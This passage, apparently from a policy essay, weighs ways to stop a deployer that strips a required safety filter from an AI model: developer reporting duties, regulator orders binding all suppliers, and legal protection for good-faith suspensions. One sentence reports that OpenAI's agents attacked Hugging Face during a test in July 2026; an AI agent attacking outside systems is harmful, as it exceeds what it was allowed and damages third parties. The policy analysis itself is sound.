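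Reporting suits developers that don't want to lose a customer, because they can keep the account open while the regulator investigates. Suppose the developer still has a 50% chance of noticing the chain's missing filter, but the law makes it 90% likely to report it. If one report in ten leads to the maximum fine, the chance of a fine rises from 2% to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 4.5%. The expected fine is €0.675m. Adding the €0.6m from the threat of withdrawal brings the total to €1.275m, enough to deter the chain.

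But developers would be tempted to report even harmless questions about slug bait, because failing to report could harm them more than reporting unnecessarily. A regulator that receives thousands of weak reports can't investigate even one in ten. The law could limit the duty to report to listed changes, such as removing a model's refusals or disabling a required filter, and require evidence with each report.

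Customers might also avoid developers that report them. Banks face less of this problem because they all have the same duty to report. A rule that applied only to developers in one country would give deployers a reason to rent models elsewhere or download them.

Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* records that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was reporting an accident with its own models during a test. Reporting a paying customer is harder, so the incident is weak evidence of whether developers would do it willingly.

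Regulators in some other industries require more than reporting. *The New Gatekeepers* describes companies that must write inspection rights into contracts with business partners and pressure or punish partners that break the rules. A similar duty would give even a small AI developer audit rights that it might be unable to negotiate with a deployer such as a bank. It would also help regulators with few staff, but *The New Gatekeepers* warns that a badly designed scheme creates "unaccountable authority". Deployers would need a way to appeal to the regulator against a developer's findings.

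### An order that binds every supplier

An order from a regulator could prevent a banned deployer from moving to another developer. It would also avoid much of the antitrust risk of a boycott, since the developers would be obeying an order rather than agreeing among themselves.

Losing every model is much worse for the chain than losing one. Suppose the chain earns €1m a month more with its assistant than without one. A 12-month order covering all suppliers would cost it €12m, compared with €3m if a single developer dropped it. If the chance of such an order were just over 8%, that would deter the €1m modification even without fines or action by developers.

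Open-weight models are the obvious gap. Fast Company Middle East notes that a few weeks after the American order of June 2026 against Anthropic's newest models, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model and then published the weights. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue more generally that the United States can't stop the spread of powerful AI through export controls. Their argument is strong when the aim is to keep a technology from a whole country, but it matters less when the target is a named retailer with shops, bank accounts and managers within the regulator's reach.

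The order should therefore bind the deployer as well as its suppliers. It could forbid the chain to run the assistant on any model, rented or downloaded, until an independent test showed that the filter worked. Once notified by the regulator, suppliers would have to refuse service for that assistant but could still serve the chain's accounts department. They would also need a list of current orders. Williams and colleagues note that checking a customer's earlier violations would require some kind of central register.

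A mistake would do more damage under this scheme than under any other, because an innocent company would have no other supplier. A government could also use the power against companies it disliked. The Pentagon's attempt to separate Anthropic from every defence contractor shows how far a broad exclusion can extend beyond the original dispute. A fair scheme would give the deployer a hearing before a long order, let it appeal to a court, and lift the order as soon as the deployer passed the test. In an emergency, the regulator could impose a short order first and hold the hearing within days.

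### Legal protection for withdrawing in good faith

Developers may hesitate to act because a customer could sue them for a mistaken suspension. A law could protect a developer that had reasonable evidence and followed a fair procedure. This would reduce K, the cost of lawsuits and retaliation, but in the example, the lost margin alone would still lead the developer to keep the chain.

Combining full protection with liability creates the opposite problem. The developer must give up any margin it earns after learning of a violation but pays nothing for a mistaken withdrawal, so even a small benefit is enough to make it withdraw access. It could cut off the chain over a handful of ambiguous questions, and the chain could not recover its losses.

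Developers could also misuse the protection to harm a competitor. The law should deny protection to a developer that gains a competitive advantage by withdrawing access, unless an independent test confirms the violation.

A more limited rule would protect only a temporary suspension, perhaps for 14 days, and only if the developer immediately sent its evidence to the regulator and the customer. The regulator could then extend the suspension, order a repair or tell the developer to restore access. The developer could act within hours, but it would be liable for the customer's losses if it kept the service off after the regulator cleared the customer. Developers could pay into a fund to compensate innocent customers for losses during the 14 days.
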